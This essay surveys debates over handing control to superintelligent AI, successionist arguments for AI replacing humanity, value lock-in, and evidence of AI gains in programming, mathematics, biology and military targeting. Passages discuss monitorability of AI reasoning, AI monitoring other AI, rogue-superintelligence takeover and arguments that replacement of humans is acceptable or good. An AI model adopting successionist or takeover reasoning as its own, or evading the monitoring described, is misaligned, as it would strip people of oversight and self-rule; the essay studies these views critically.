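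Perplexity is conveniently a single number, but companies can compare results only if they use the same text, count its parts in the same way and keep it out of their training data. A model can also become more capable through extra training, better tools or more time to reason without getting better at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity is especially awkward for a limit defined relative to people, because Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found in *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022) that people were already worse at predicting the next token than quite small language models. Perplexity could therefore show that one model was ahead of another, but other tests would be needed to measure how far either was ahead of people.

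For the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on monitorability, which is how well people can tell what a model is doing and why, for example by reading the reasoning it writes out. The company says models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Monitorability is closer than perplexity to what control requires, because people need to know what an AI is doing before they can contest it. The statement sets no pass mark. If other AIs did most of the monitoring, people would also have to decide how much to trust those AIs.

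As Mowshowitz describes Barak's plan, people would use AI to monitor other AI, and aligned systems would stay far enough ahead of misaligned ones to stop them from becoming able to endanger the world. Barak thinks the current path will not achieve this.

Mowshowitz thinks that, apart from not building superintelligent AI at all, every alternative to handover that he knows of either involves something worse or is too unstable to last. In his view, most AI companies know that people do not want a handover, but they have no better plan than to talk about democracy and hope that wiser AIs will help them find one.

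He finds no stable arrangement but does not prove that none exists. Still, OpenAI's proposal faces the problem he describes, because it leaves each company or state with the same incentive to cheat as in the air-defence game. Not building superintelligence requires a similar agreement, with similar inspections, so it may be unstable for the same reason. Its one advantage is that if the agreement breaks down, people do not already depend on the systems it was meant to restrain.

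### Disagreements about value and about feasibility

Some of these people disagree about what would be good, and others about what is possible.

| | Would handing over to an aligned AI be good? | Could people keep control of a superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Bentham's Bulldog | Yes, if the AI reflects well on ethics | Not in the long run |
| Alexander | Plausibly | Only with help from AIs that support democracy |
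| Amodei | No | Yes, under democratic government |
| OpenAI | No | Only if limits keep it within people's reach |
| Mowshowitz | Unwanted, but most alternatives are worse | He knows of no stable way |
| Teslo | No | She leaves this open |

Evidence could settle much of what divides Amodei, OpenAI and Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz's pessimism would look less justified if monitoring kept up with AI capabilities for several generations of models, or if rival companies obeyed a shared limit that cost them money. Amodei's confidence in democratic control would be harder to defend if companies broke the first such limit within months. Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, wants governments to start collecting some of this evidence by requiring companies to report how much of the relevant work they have automated.

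Even proof that an AI was aligned would not settle the disagreement between Teslo and Bentham's Bulldog, because it would answer Teslo's doubts about benevolence but not her questions about consent. They disagree about whether people lose something important when a wiser ruler makes their decisions, and any such loss would be no smaller under a better ruler.

What someone should conclude about building superintelligence depends on whether they think handing over control would be harmful and whether they think people can keep it. Someone who sees no harm in a handover can support building superintelligence as soon as alignment is secure, even if human control would then end. Someone who thinks that self-rule matters, and that people can keep it, can support building superintelligence within limits. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control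 over its future. If Mowshowitz is right that nobody can keep such control, OpenAI's principle implies that it should not build superintelligence.

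## The argument that replacement by artificial successors matters little in the long run

Supporters of handover expect people to survive and benefit, whereas successionists would accept or welcome replacement by artificial minds even if no humans remained. Some successionists also argue that replacement would matter little in the very long run, because humanity in its present form will end anyway.

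The argument runs as follows:

1. Something will replace humanity, or change it beyond recognition, whatever people do now.
2. Values drift from one generation to the next, so even biological descendants will end up with values that people today would not share.
3. What matters about humanity is its minds and what they achieve, not the species they belong to.
4. Artificial minds could have such lives and achievements too, so replacement by them would lose little.

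### Inevitable, acceptable and good

Successionists often move between claiming that replacement is inevitable, that it is acceptable, and that it is good. The first claim is a forecast. The second means that nobody has good reason to prevent replacement, and the third means that people have reason to bring it about.

Richard Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the University of Alberta, argues that AI, or humans augmented by it, will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons: no single government or organisation decides how the world is run, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things around will over time gain resources and power.

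Sutton told Patel that some versions of this would be bad, but he has been less guarded elsewhere. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports that he expects superintelligent agents to be an "unalloyed good". In the abstract of a talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) urged people to embrace AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

The roboticist Hans Moravec also welcomed the forecast. In *Mind Children* (1988), he expected intelligent machines to behave like grown children, who seek their own fortunes while their ageing parents fade away. The economist Robin Hanson relies more on the second premise. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he argued that much fear of AI is really fear of change, since human descendants would also come to differ greatly from people today.

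Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, relies on the third premise. He argues that an asteroid that destroyed all complex life would end everything of value on Earth, whereas AIs that took over could build a civilisation across many galaxies. Anyone who counts all welfare equally needs evidence that this civilisation would be worse than a human one. Barnett still thinks human extinction would be terrible for the people alive at the time.

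According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella thinks the purpose of AI should be to create a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and wise that people would gladly let it decide the future of life.

| | Will replacement happen anyway? | Would it be acceptable or good? |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Yes | Good |
| Sutton | Yes, by AI or augmented humans | Good, though some versions would be bad |
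| Hanson | Great change will, with or without AI | Acceptable, as other change is |
| Barnett | His argument does not need this | No worse on an impartial view, but terrible for people it kills |
| Faggella | His argument does not need this | Good, if the successor is worthy |

People can also accept the forecast and regret it, as the AI developer whom Teslo quotes does.

### How many people hold the view

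Sigal Samuel brought the term to a wide audience in May 2026 with Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*. She applies it to people who see AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand the world over to it even if humans went extinct.

Nobody knows how many people hold this view. According to Futurism, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier told the Wall Street Journal that they were few but held very influential positions, without giving a number. Much of the evidence about well-known figures is second-hand or ambiguous. For example, the physicist Max Tegmark recalls that at a party in 2015, Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution.

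Elon Musk argued against Page that night, but his position is now less clear. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader", a reference to the small program that starts a computer's main software. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that the psychologist Gary Marcus took the post to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. The post could equally have been a joke or a forecast.

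Sam Altman used the same image in 2017, writing that people could either be a bootloader for digital intelligence and fade away, or merge with it. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* presents this alongside his May 2026 statement that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them.

Merging with AI is a different goal from building a successor. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) objects that the word "successionism" obscures how many people in Silicon Valley want to become digital beings but reject replacement by separate AIs. Some of them say that ordinary humans could live alongside these posthumans. Torres finds this implausible because posthumans would have no use for biological people who consumed valuable resources. That prediction is far from certain, since humans have driven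 many species to extinction but have also paid to protect others that are of no practical use to them.

Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, expects successionism to spread for psychological reasons. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he argues that thinking about AI risk is painful, and that people can relieve the discomfort by coming to see replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. This may explain the view's appeal, but it doesn't show that the view is false.

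### Whether something will replace humanity anyway

The first step in Sutton's argument is that nobody has the authority to stop AI development everywhere. Governments can sometimes act together, as they did when they banned ozone-destroying chemicals, although that ban required them to give up far less than forgoing superintelligence might. His fourth step, that the most intelligent things gain power, fits the relationship between humans and other animals but fits human societies poorly, since the most intelligent people seldom rule them. Competition supports this step better than intelligence alone, because states and companies that delegate to capable AI may defeat those that don't.

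Even if all four steps are right, the future could still belong to augmented humans. Scott Alexander doubts this would last. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), he points out that for about ten years after Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone. Today the grandmaster adds nothing. He expects a merged human and AI to fall behind a pure AI in the same way. But people might keep augmented humans in charge for reasons other than winning, which is all that matters to chess players, as long as they could do so despite competition.

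Even if replacement by AI were inevitable, its timing and manner would still matter. Without medical advances, nearly everyone now alive will be dead by 2150, but it matters a great deal whether an AI kills them next year. Urging people to build successors would also be pointless if successors were certain to arrive anyway. And if people can influence what happens, they can also ask for something better.

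Sutton also told Patel that any change should be voluntary. A change is voluntary only if people can refuse it, so this condition gives them a reason to keep control until they have decided whether to accept it.

### Whether successors are like descendants

Sutton thinks of AIs as children, and he expects children to go on developing values that seem strange to their parents and grandparents. In remarks to the Wall Street Journal, reproduced in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Barnett makes a related comparison to human generations, each of which eventually dies and leaves the world to people who did not exist before.

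Patel replied that drift can be for the worse. A Russian who disliked the tsar in the 1900s still had good reason to ask what kind of change the revolutionaries wanted. People would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis, even though Nazis were human. Parents can teach a child honesty and a refusal to do harm without planning the child's career, and Patel thinks developers should aim for something similar with AI.

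Human values also drift only within limits, because every generation inherits roughly the same needs and emotions. That is why readers can still recognise Gilgamesh's grief for his friend in a poem nearly four thousand years old. An AI trained on human writing might pick up some of these concerns, but it would not inherit the body that gave rise to them. Its values could drift much further and faster from ours.

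Ordinary generations overlap, too. Parents spend about two decades raising their children, and the children do not usually take away their parents' rights when they grow up. Parents cannot switch off a grown child who becomes dangerous, but society can rely on courts and prisons, partly because people cannot quickly make large numbers of copies of themselves.

In *When Is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?* (2018), Paul Christiano rejected the comparison of AIs to children. He thought it would be just as accurate to compare them to the corporations people create. Optimists imagine artificial children spreading through the universe and making their own strange kind of art, but he found it equally realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo doing so in pursuit of a strange kind of profit.

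### Shiller's case for letting humanity die out

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that replacement would be good even if it is not inevitable. He starts from a principle many people accept, that it would be wrong to make ourselves richer by warming the planet if this harmed future generations far more than it benefited us. It would be wrong even though the choice affects who will be born, so the people it harms would not otherwise have existed.

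Shiller infers that people should also greatly improve the lives of future generations when this requires comparatively little sacrifice. He sees no good way to accept the first principle and reject the second. If present choices determine who will exist, they seldom make any particular future person better or worse off. They bring either a happier or an unhappier group into existence, and the reason to avoid the unhappier group is also a reason to choose the happier one.

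Human lives are far from ideal, because people age, fall ill, want what they cannot have and treat each other cruelly. Shiller assumes that engineers will one day be able to build minds that match ours in every morally relevant way and lack these faults. The land, energy and materials that keep humans alive could then support artificial creatures with better lives. He concludes that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent" thing to do. He finds it about as plausible that people should replace all other animal life on Earth.

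Some people think a life without frailty would lack depth. Shiller replies that designers could give artificial creatures obstacles to overcome, including a real chance of failure.

He rules out force and suicide, and he does not want to bar anyone from having natural children. Instead, each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. Extinction would be hard to achieve under these conditions because nearly everyone would have to agree to it, and their descendants would have to keep agreeing. If 99% of people chose to have no children, the other 1% would still number about 80 million. If their numbers then grew by 1% a year, the population would return to eight billion in under 500 years.

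The argument from scarce resources is also weaker if civilisation spreads beyond Earth. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so leaving the Sun to humans would deprive the successors of at most one hundred-billionth of the galaxy's stars. A strict totalist would still object, since the Sun's energy could probably sustain far more digital minds than people. But anyone who gives some weight to humanity's survival can support creating happy artificial minds elsewhere without wanting humans to disappear.

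### Whether successors would be conscious

Shiller's argument fails if artificial minds have no experiences, because then their lives could not go well or badly for them. He admits that he cannot properly defend the assumption that they would be conscious. He argues briefly that neurons produce human behaviour, that artificial parts could copy what neurons do, and that we would have strong reason to think a being built this way had experiences.

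Alexander compares a society of distinct AIs, with hopes, political squabbles and their own art, to a single unconscious system that turns the galaxy into paperclips. He could accept the first as humanity's successor, but he thinks the permanent disappearance of consciousness might be a total loss. Human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and current AI has nothing resembling them. Sutton is more confident. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes him as saying that human understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans". In the same article, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio responded that Sutton and Page wanted to play dice with humanity's future.

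Consciousness alone would not make a successor good, since a conscious AI could suffer or cause suffering. Christiano guessed that an AI that did not share human values but flourished on its own terms would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing at alignment, though he said that further thought could move the figure to zero or above 90%.

Barnett argues that if nobody knows whether an AI civilisation would be better or worse than a human one, people should suspend judgement rather than assume it would be worse. But because replacement is irreversible, uncertainty is a reason to keep control. Suppose a human future is worth 1, and an AI future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2. Replacing humanity today is worth 1 on average, the same as never doing it. If people first find out which AI future they would get, they can choose it if it is worth 2 and keep the human future otherwise.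 Waiting is then worth 1.5 on average, provided that research can answer the question and people can stay in control until it does.

### Successors as insurance against extinction

*Human Extinction and AI* (Lavazza and Vilaça, 2024) treats artificial successors as a last resort. It holds that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that their extinction would be a loss to the universe. It suggests that people could prepare humanoid robots to carry on what is best in humanity if runaway climate change or incurable viruses made extinction likely.

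Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that each robot might learn a particular person's memories, voice, tastes and attachments. They model the robots on Klara, the robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, whose owner wants her to take the place of a dying daughter. There would be too few robots to copy everyone, so an algorithm would help select the people and traits to preserve. They expect that the robots would probably not be conscious. They argue that the robots would still preserve part of the value of human life, because the robots could behave morally and might even restart biological life from chemicals.

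A published reply, *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, objects that people might do better to spend the effort on avoiding extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of extinction is 2% and that robots would preserve a tenth of what extinction would otherwise destroy. Having the robots ready would then be worth as much as cutting the risk to 1.8%, so preparing them would make sense only if it took less effort than that cut.

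Another objection in the reply is that the plan would probably fail against a rogue superintelligence, which might take the robots' computers for its own use. A network of friendly AIs strong enough to prevent this could presumably have saved the humans as well.

The reply's deepest objection is that a world of unconscious machines seems to have little value, even if they make scientific discoveries. For similar reasons, few people would want extra decades of life as an unaware sleepwalker, even one who wrote novels or played the piano brilliantly. The reply concludes that the proposal would be much stronger if the successors were conscious.

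It would be hard to know whether artificial successors were conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça describe a test by the philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner that involves asking a machine about ideas such as reincarnation and out-of-body experiences. They acknowledge that advanced language models could easily pass it unless developers limited their training. A model trained on many human accounts of leaving the body can discuss the subject whether or not it has ever experienced anything.

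Accepting this kind of insurance does not give anyone a reason to replace humanity if it could survive. Lavazza and Vilaça compare a world of robots with an empty world, whereas Shiller compares a world of robots with one full of people.

### Whether preferring humans is a prejudice

At the 2015 party, Page reportedly called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over future digital life. If two minds have the same capacities, it can look arbitrary to value one more because it is made of living cells. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2015) argues that AIs with no morally relevant differences from humans would deserve similar consideration. It adds that people would probably have extra duties to such AIs because they created them.

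Equal consideration does not oblige anyone to make way for someone else. The citizens of two countries can matter equally without either population having to die out so that the other can use its land. A parent can put her own children first without believing they are worth more than other children. People could therefore recognise the rights of conscious AIs and still refuse to be replaced by them.

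Bernard Williams defended partiality towards humans in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published in 2006. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. He thought that anyone who sided with the aliens because their reasoning was impartial would invite the question "Which side are you on?" He also denied that there is a cosmic point of view from which human life matters or fails to matter. This conflicts with Sutton, who asked people to take "the point of view of the universe" and ranked the arrival of designed minds with the appearance of stars, planets and life.

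A racist could also appeal to loyalty to his own group. Williams answered that racists usually feel a need to give some further reason, such as a false claim about intelligence, whereas people readily accept that someone is human as a reason to help them. This describes how people argue now, but it does not prove that they are right to favor their own species, and a society that included conscious AIs might come to disagree.

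Alexander imagines a simpler case in which an alien fleet is coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. He thinks even Page would want humans to defend themselves, however advanced the aliens were, and he compares the humans to Native Americans, who could resist colonists without being racist. In his view, this defence is justified by rights to life, liberty and property that don't depend on species. Those rights count against replacement by force but not against Shiller's voluntary version.

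### What humanity's end would cost the living

Shiller's principle applies only when people would lose comparatively little by acting, so whether it supports replacement depends on how much they would lose if humanity ended peacefully.

In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), the philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when they could replace them with somewhat better ones. Someone who would exchange an old friend for a slightly funnier one values only the good company the friend provides, not the friend. Cohen accepted that a large enough improvement could justify a loss. His argument is therefore a better reply to someone who offers slightly happier minds than to Shiller, who expects much better lives. It would also give people reason to keep the successors once they existed.

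Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) gives a more personal reason. In its central thought experiment, as Danaher summarises it in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, you will live a normal lifespan, but you know that a catastrophe will destroy all human life 30 days after your death. Scheffler expects this knowledge would make many of your projects pointless, even though nothing bad happens to you. You would have less reason to look for a cure for cancer or write a great book if nobody would be left to use or read it.

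Scheffler also considered a world in which everyone becomes infertile and nobody dies early. Shiller's peaceful extinction closely resembles it, except that artificial beings keep the last humans company. Danaher argues that such beings could make up for the loss. He thinks people need a "collective afterlife" of human-like beings who continue after them, and that those beings need not belong to our species. Artificial offspring who are less prone to disease might be more likely to survive than human children.

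Danaher's argument is a serious answer to Scheffler, but it applies only to successors who perceive the world much as people do and share many human values and interests. An AI that won a race for power might care nothing for cures or books. His argument also supports having artificial offspring alongside human children, since both together would be more likely to survive than either alone.

Danaher acknowledges that readers who do not share Scheffler's reaction to the doomsday case will probably not be moved. Some people care about their own lives and their friends but are indifferent to what happens centuries later. A peaceful end to humanity may well be a small loss to them, though it could be a great loss to anyone whose work is meant to outlast their own life.

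### The long horizon and lock-in

The appeal to the length of the future is easiest to assess with numbers, which here are illustrative. Suppose human control would end anyway, with a 0.1% chance of ending each year. It would then last 1,000 years on average. If some civilisation survives for a billion years, those 1,000 years are a millionth of the total, so losing them seems to matter very little.

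But the value of 1,000 years does not depend on how many years come after them. If the later era would be equally good whether we keep control or lose it today, it cancels out when we compare the two options, and the 1,000 years are the whole difference between them.

How control ends might also affect the later era. A violent takeover by an AI with arbitrary goals could leave a very different civilisation from a slow transition to minds that people had learned to trust. If the manner of the transition changed the value of every later year by 1%, the difference over a billion years would equal the value of 10 million full years, or 10,000 times the value of the 1,000 years of human control.

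Drifting values could gradually erase this effect. If it fades at a constant rate and lasts L years on average, it is worth 0.01 × L years.

| How long the effect lasts on average | What it is worth | Compared with 1,000 years of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 10 years | One hundredth |
| 100,000 years | 1,000 years | Equal |
| 10 million years | 100,000 years | 100 times |
| The whole billion years | 10 million years | 10,000 times |

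The answer therefore depends on lock-in, meaning a state of affairs that stays fixed for a very long time once someone has set it. Every extra year of the future makes the transition more important if its effect is permanent, but even another billion years make no difference if the effect fades within 1,000 years. Even a one-in-10,000 chance of permanence would make the expected effect as large as the 1,000 years of control.

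No ruler or institution has kept its values fixed for anything like this long. Rulers die, rivals conquer them, and successors reinterpret their instructions. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI could remove these causes of change. A digital mind would not have to age, and it could store exact copies of its values and check itself against them for errors. If no rival were strong enough to challenge it, it might preserve the same goals for millions of years or longer. Their argument concerns what technology would allow and does not show that anyone will do this.

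Values have always drifted in a world of mortal people with imperfect memories, but a change to artificial successors could end that drift. This possibility undermines the use of value drift to dismiss the transition. Shiller hopes that replacement might create a perpetual utopia, and says that the reasons for replacement would grow stronger as its benefits accumulated. If so, a bad replacement that lasted as long would be correspondingly worse.

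Lock-in could also happen under human control. A dictator with loyal AIs might make his own values permanent, and many people would prefer a wise artificial successor to that. The ability to notice and correct mistakes is what protects the long-term future, and some artificial civilisations might have it while some human governments lack it.

The assumption of a constant 0.1% yearly risk is also doubtful, because people might learn to keep control more securely. If there were a 10% chance that they would soon bring the yearly risk close to zero, human control would last about 100 million years on average. That is a tenth of the billion-year future, compared with a millionth if the risk stayed constant.

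These figures don't change what happens to the people alive at the time. If a takeover killed eight billion people who had an average of 40 years left, they would lose 320 billion years of life, whether civilisation then lasted a century or a billion years. If people instead survived under artificial rulers, they would have no say in how they were governed for the rest of their lives. Sutton told Patel that most people already have little influence over nuclear weapons or governments. That is true of almost any individual, but citizens acting together can remove a government, and they might not be able to remove artificial successors.

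Barnett's own case for building AI quickly is based on benefits to people alive today. He thinks advanced AI could cure ageing and other diseases in time to help people who would otherwise die, and Bostrom's life-expectancy calculation rests on the same possibility. People would get those benefits only if the AI left them alive.

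## Gains observed so far in the economy, science and the military

Arguments for accepting the risks of superintelligence rely on benefits that nobody has yet received, because no existing system is superintelligent. Current AI offers some evidence about those benefits. People have delegated programming, mathematical research, the search for new enzymes and parts of military targeting to it, and have measured or at least described the gains.

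### Software and company profits

Programming is the best-measured case. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for checking before it goes into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month, so the company roughly reached its target after ten months.

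Other things changed at the company over those months, so AI may not explain the whole increase. He and his colleagues therefore measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI, and compared that with the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a 46% gain. Output jumps by about 12% when a developer adopts the tools and keeps rising with use.

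Even the 46% gain is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and the most productive may have used it most. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted, give average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that builds up over time. They also regard the company as close to a best case, since it did not limit spending on AI tools. Monthly spending on one of them, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. The gain was 44% in code projects begun since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, which could be chance.

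More pull requests do not necessarily mean more useful software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many of today's apparent non-users may be using AI privately. The table shows output after a developer has adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

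| Measure of output | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at every step towards something a customer can use. Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in four large marketplaces. The number has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps has not. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or users need time to find them.

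Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gain by weak links. Software has to pass through several stages, and people still do much of the work in the later ones, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. How much this matters depends on how well AI output can stand in for human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that it stands in poorly. Let A be the output of a stage that AI speeds up and H the human effort in the next stage, both equal to 1 at the start. If the two have equal weight, an assumption made here for simplicity, then:

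output = (½ × A^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

Doubling A raises output by 21%, and multiplying A by ten raises output by 26%. Even an infinite amount of code would add almost nothing more. To increase output further, the company must hire more reviewers or let AI do the reviewing.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is some evidence that quality held up, though this measure misses defects that nobody has noticed yet. The weak-link model implies that much of the remaining gain would come from automating work that people still do, including checking the AI. A company that wants that gain therefore has a reason to give up some of its control.

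Estimates for programmers in general are much lower. *Who is using AI to code?* (*Science*, 2026) used a classifier trained to recognise AI-written code in the work of 160,097 developers. It estimates that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States and had raised quarterly output by 3.6%. The output estimate is lower partly because it reflects typical use, whereas the GitHub study measures people who have adopted every kind of tool. Older experiments cited by He and colleagues also disagree. With AI, programmers finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster in some trials, but experienced open-source developers were 19% slower in another study.

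Individual productivity gains from AI have so far had little visible effect on profits across the wider economy. In the survey behind McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), eight in ten respondents said AI had made them more productive. But IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that only 37% attributed any of their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes to AI, almost the same share as a year earlier. Over that year, the share of large organisations expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40%.

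These are managers' impressions rather than audited accounts. The 37% counts organisations that report any effect, so it would not change if the same organisations gained more. Some benefits may not show up in profits, because competition can lead companies to pass savings on to customers as lower prices. Still, if AI were already transforming most large companies, more of their managers would probably have noticed an effect on earnings.

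### Mathematics

The most striking results are in mathematics, where AI now works on problems that experts had failed to solve. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and, on 6 October 2026, published 722 manuscripts on 372 of them. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's reasoning. If every claim held up, the model would have made significant progress on about 9% of the problems it was given.

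Many of the claims still need checking. Mathematicians can translate a proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each logical step. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of publication because a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and the other two depended on it. The company revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

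Experts have not read all 722 manuscripts. If they had, three withdrawals would be a very good record. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects that most of the results are correct or fixable but that some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve.

Passing a Lean check does not guarantee that the proof in the paper is correct either, because the two proofs may differ. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof did not match the one in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a correct solution. OpenAI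 says its models may have produced two different proofs.

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. It released two of them, on the Kakeya conjecture in geometry and on the limits of fast algorithms, for experts to examine. The third is a 1,147-page proof about the Yang–Mills theory used in physics. OpenAI is withholding it while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so outsiders cannot yet count it as a gain.

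Such announcements have been wrong before. In 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had only found existing solutions that the keeper of a website about the problems had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. The evidence for the 2026 results is much stronger, since a computer has checked many of the proofs and experts can read most of the rest.

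Mathematicians cannot always understand the texts by reading them. Infobae quotes Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University, who called some of them AI slop, and Melissa Lee of Monash University, whose colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. But Michael Douglas of Harvard thinks the release began a new era. Both reactions are reasonable, because a proof that Lean accepts and nobody understands gives mathematicians a reliable answer but few ideas they can use elsewhere.

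Mathematics is unusually suited to delegation to AI because software such as Lean can check a finished proof without anyone having to trust whoever wrote it. An official who lets an AI distribute medical research money has no comparable check. She has to wait years for the treatments, and even then she cannot see what different grants would have produced.

### Biology

Anthropic's main claim in biology is that Claude found a possible starting point for medicine. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues had Claude search 1.9 billion clusters of proteins for unusual examples of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours and chose 20 candidates from more than 200,000 genes, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. The company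 says this would have taken an expert weeks or months. One agent noticed a row of repeated DNA sequences next to a gene for such an enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes.

Nobody knows what the new system does. Anthropic's scientists put the repeated DNA into bacteria and confirmed that it produces small RNA molecules. They have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses those molecules, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026). In TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in Claude'u virüslerin genetik kodu ile çalışmaya başladı*, Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, says the results are very interesting but do not demonstrate gene editing. The article reported in October that no peer-reviewed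 journal had yet published the work.

Mario Rodriguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen disputes the credit. He says that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched its work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). He told TRT Haber that the two findings are the same, not merely related. His research was unpublished, so outsiders could not easily compare them. If he is right, the system is more likely to be real, but Claude's achievement is smaller. Two mathematicians have similarly accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas on the Navier–Stokes problem, which OpenAI denies.

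Anthropic has firmer evidence in protein design, because outside companies helped test the results. Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 targets, an early step in making some drugs, and succeeded for 14. According to pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*, up to 35% of Claude's designs worked, compared with 10% to 15% in a typical project. Researchers had already studied most of the targets extensively, which made comparison possible but may also have made the task easier. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports success rates from 0% to 90% for individual targets. A protein that attaches to its target in a laboratory must still be tested for safety and usefulness in people, and most drug candidates fail at that stage.

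### Targeting, drones and command

Armed forces publish much less, and they mostly describe gains in speed and savings in staff. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps uses the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and other data and uses AI to pick out possible targets. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that about 20 people using Maven could match the work of a targeting centre that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison draws on exercises rather than combat.

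People still made the decisions, but the corps was aiming for a thousand an hour, which would give a team of 20 people 72 seconds per decision. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the corps' analysts identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, and Maven about 60%. Human checking therefore mattered, and a faster pace would weaken it first.

In Ukraine, AI has helped drones hit their targets despite Russian jamming. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that drones that steer themselves on the final approach succeed 70% to 80% of the time, compared with 10% to 20% for manually controlled drones. At the midpoints of those ranges, a hit takes between one and two drones on average, instead of about seven. A person normally chooses the target first, but can no longer call off the attack if jamming cuts the connection.

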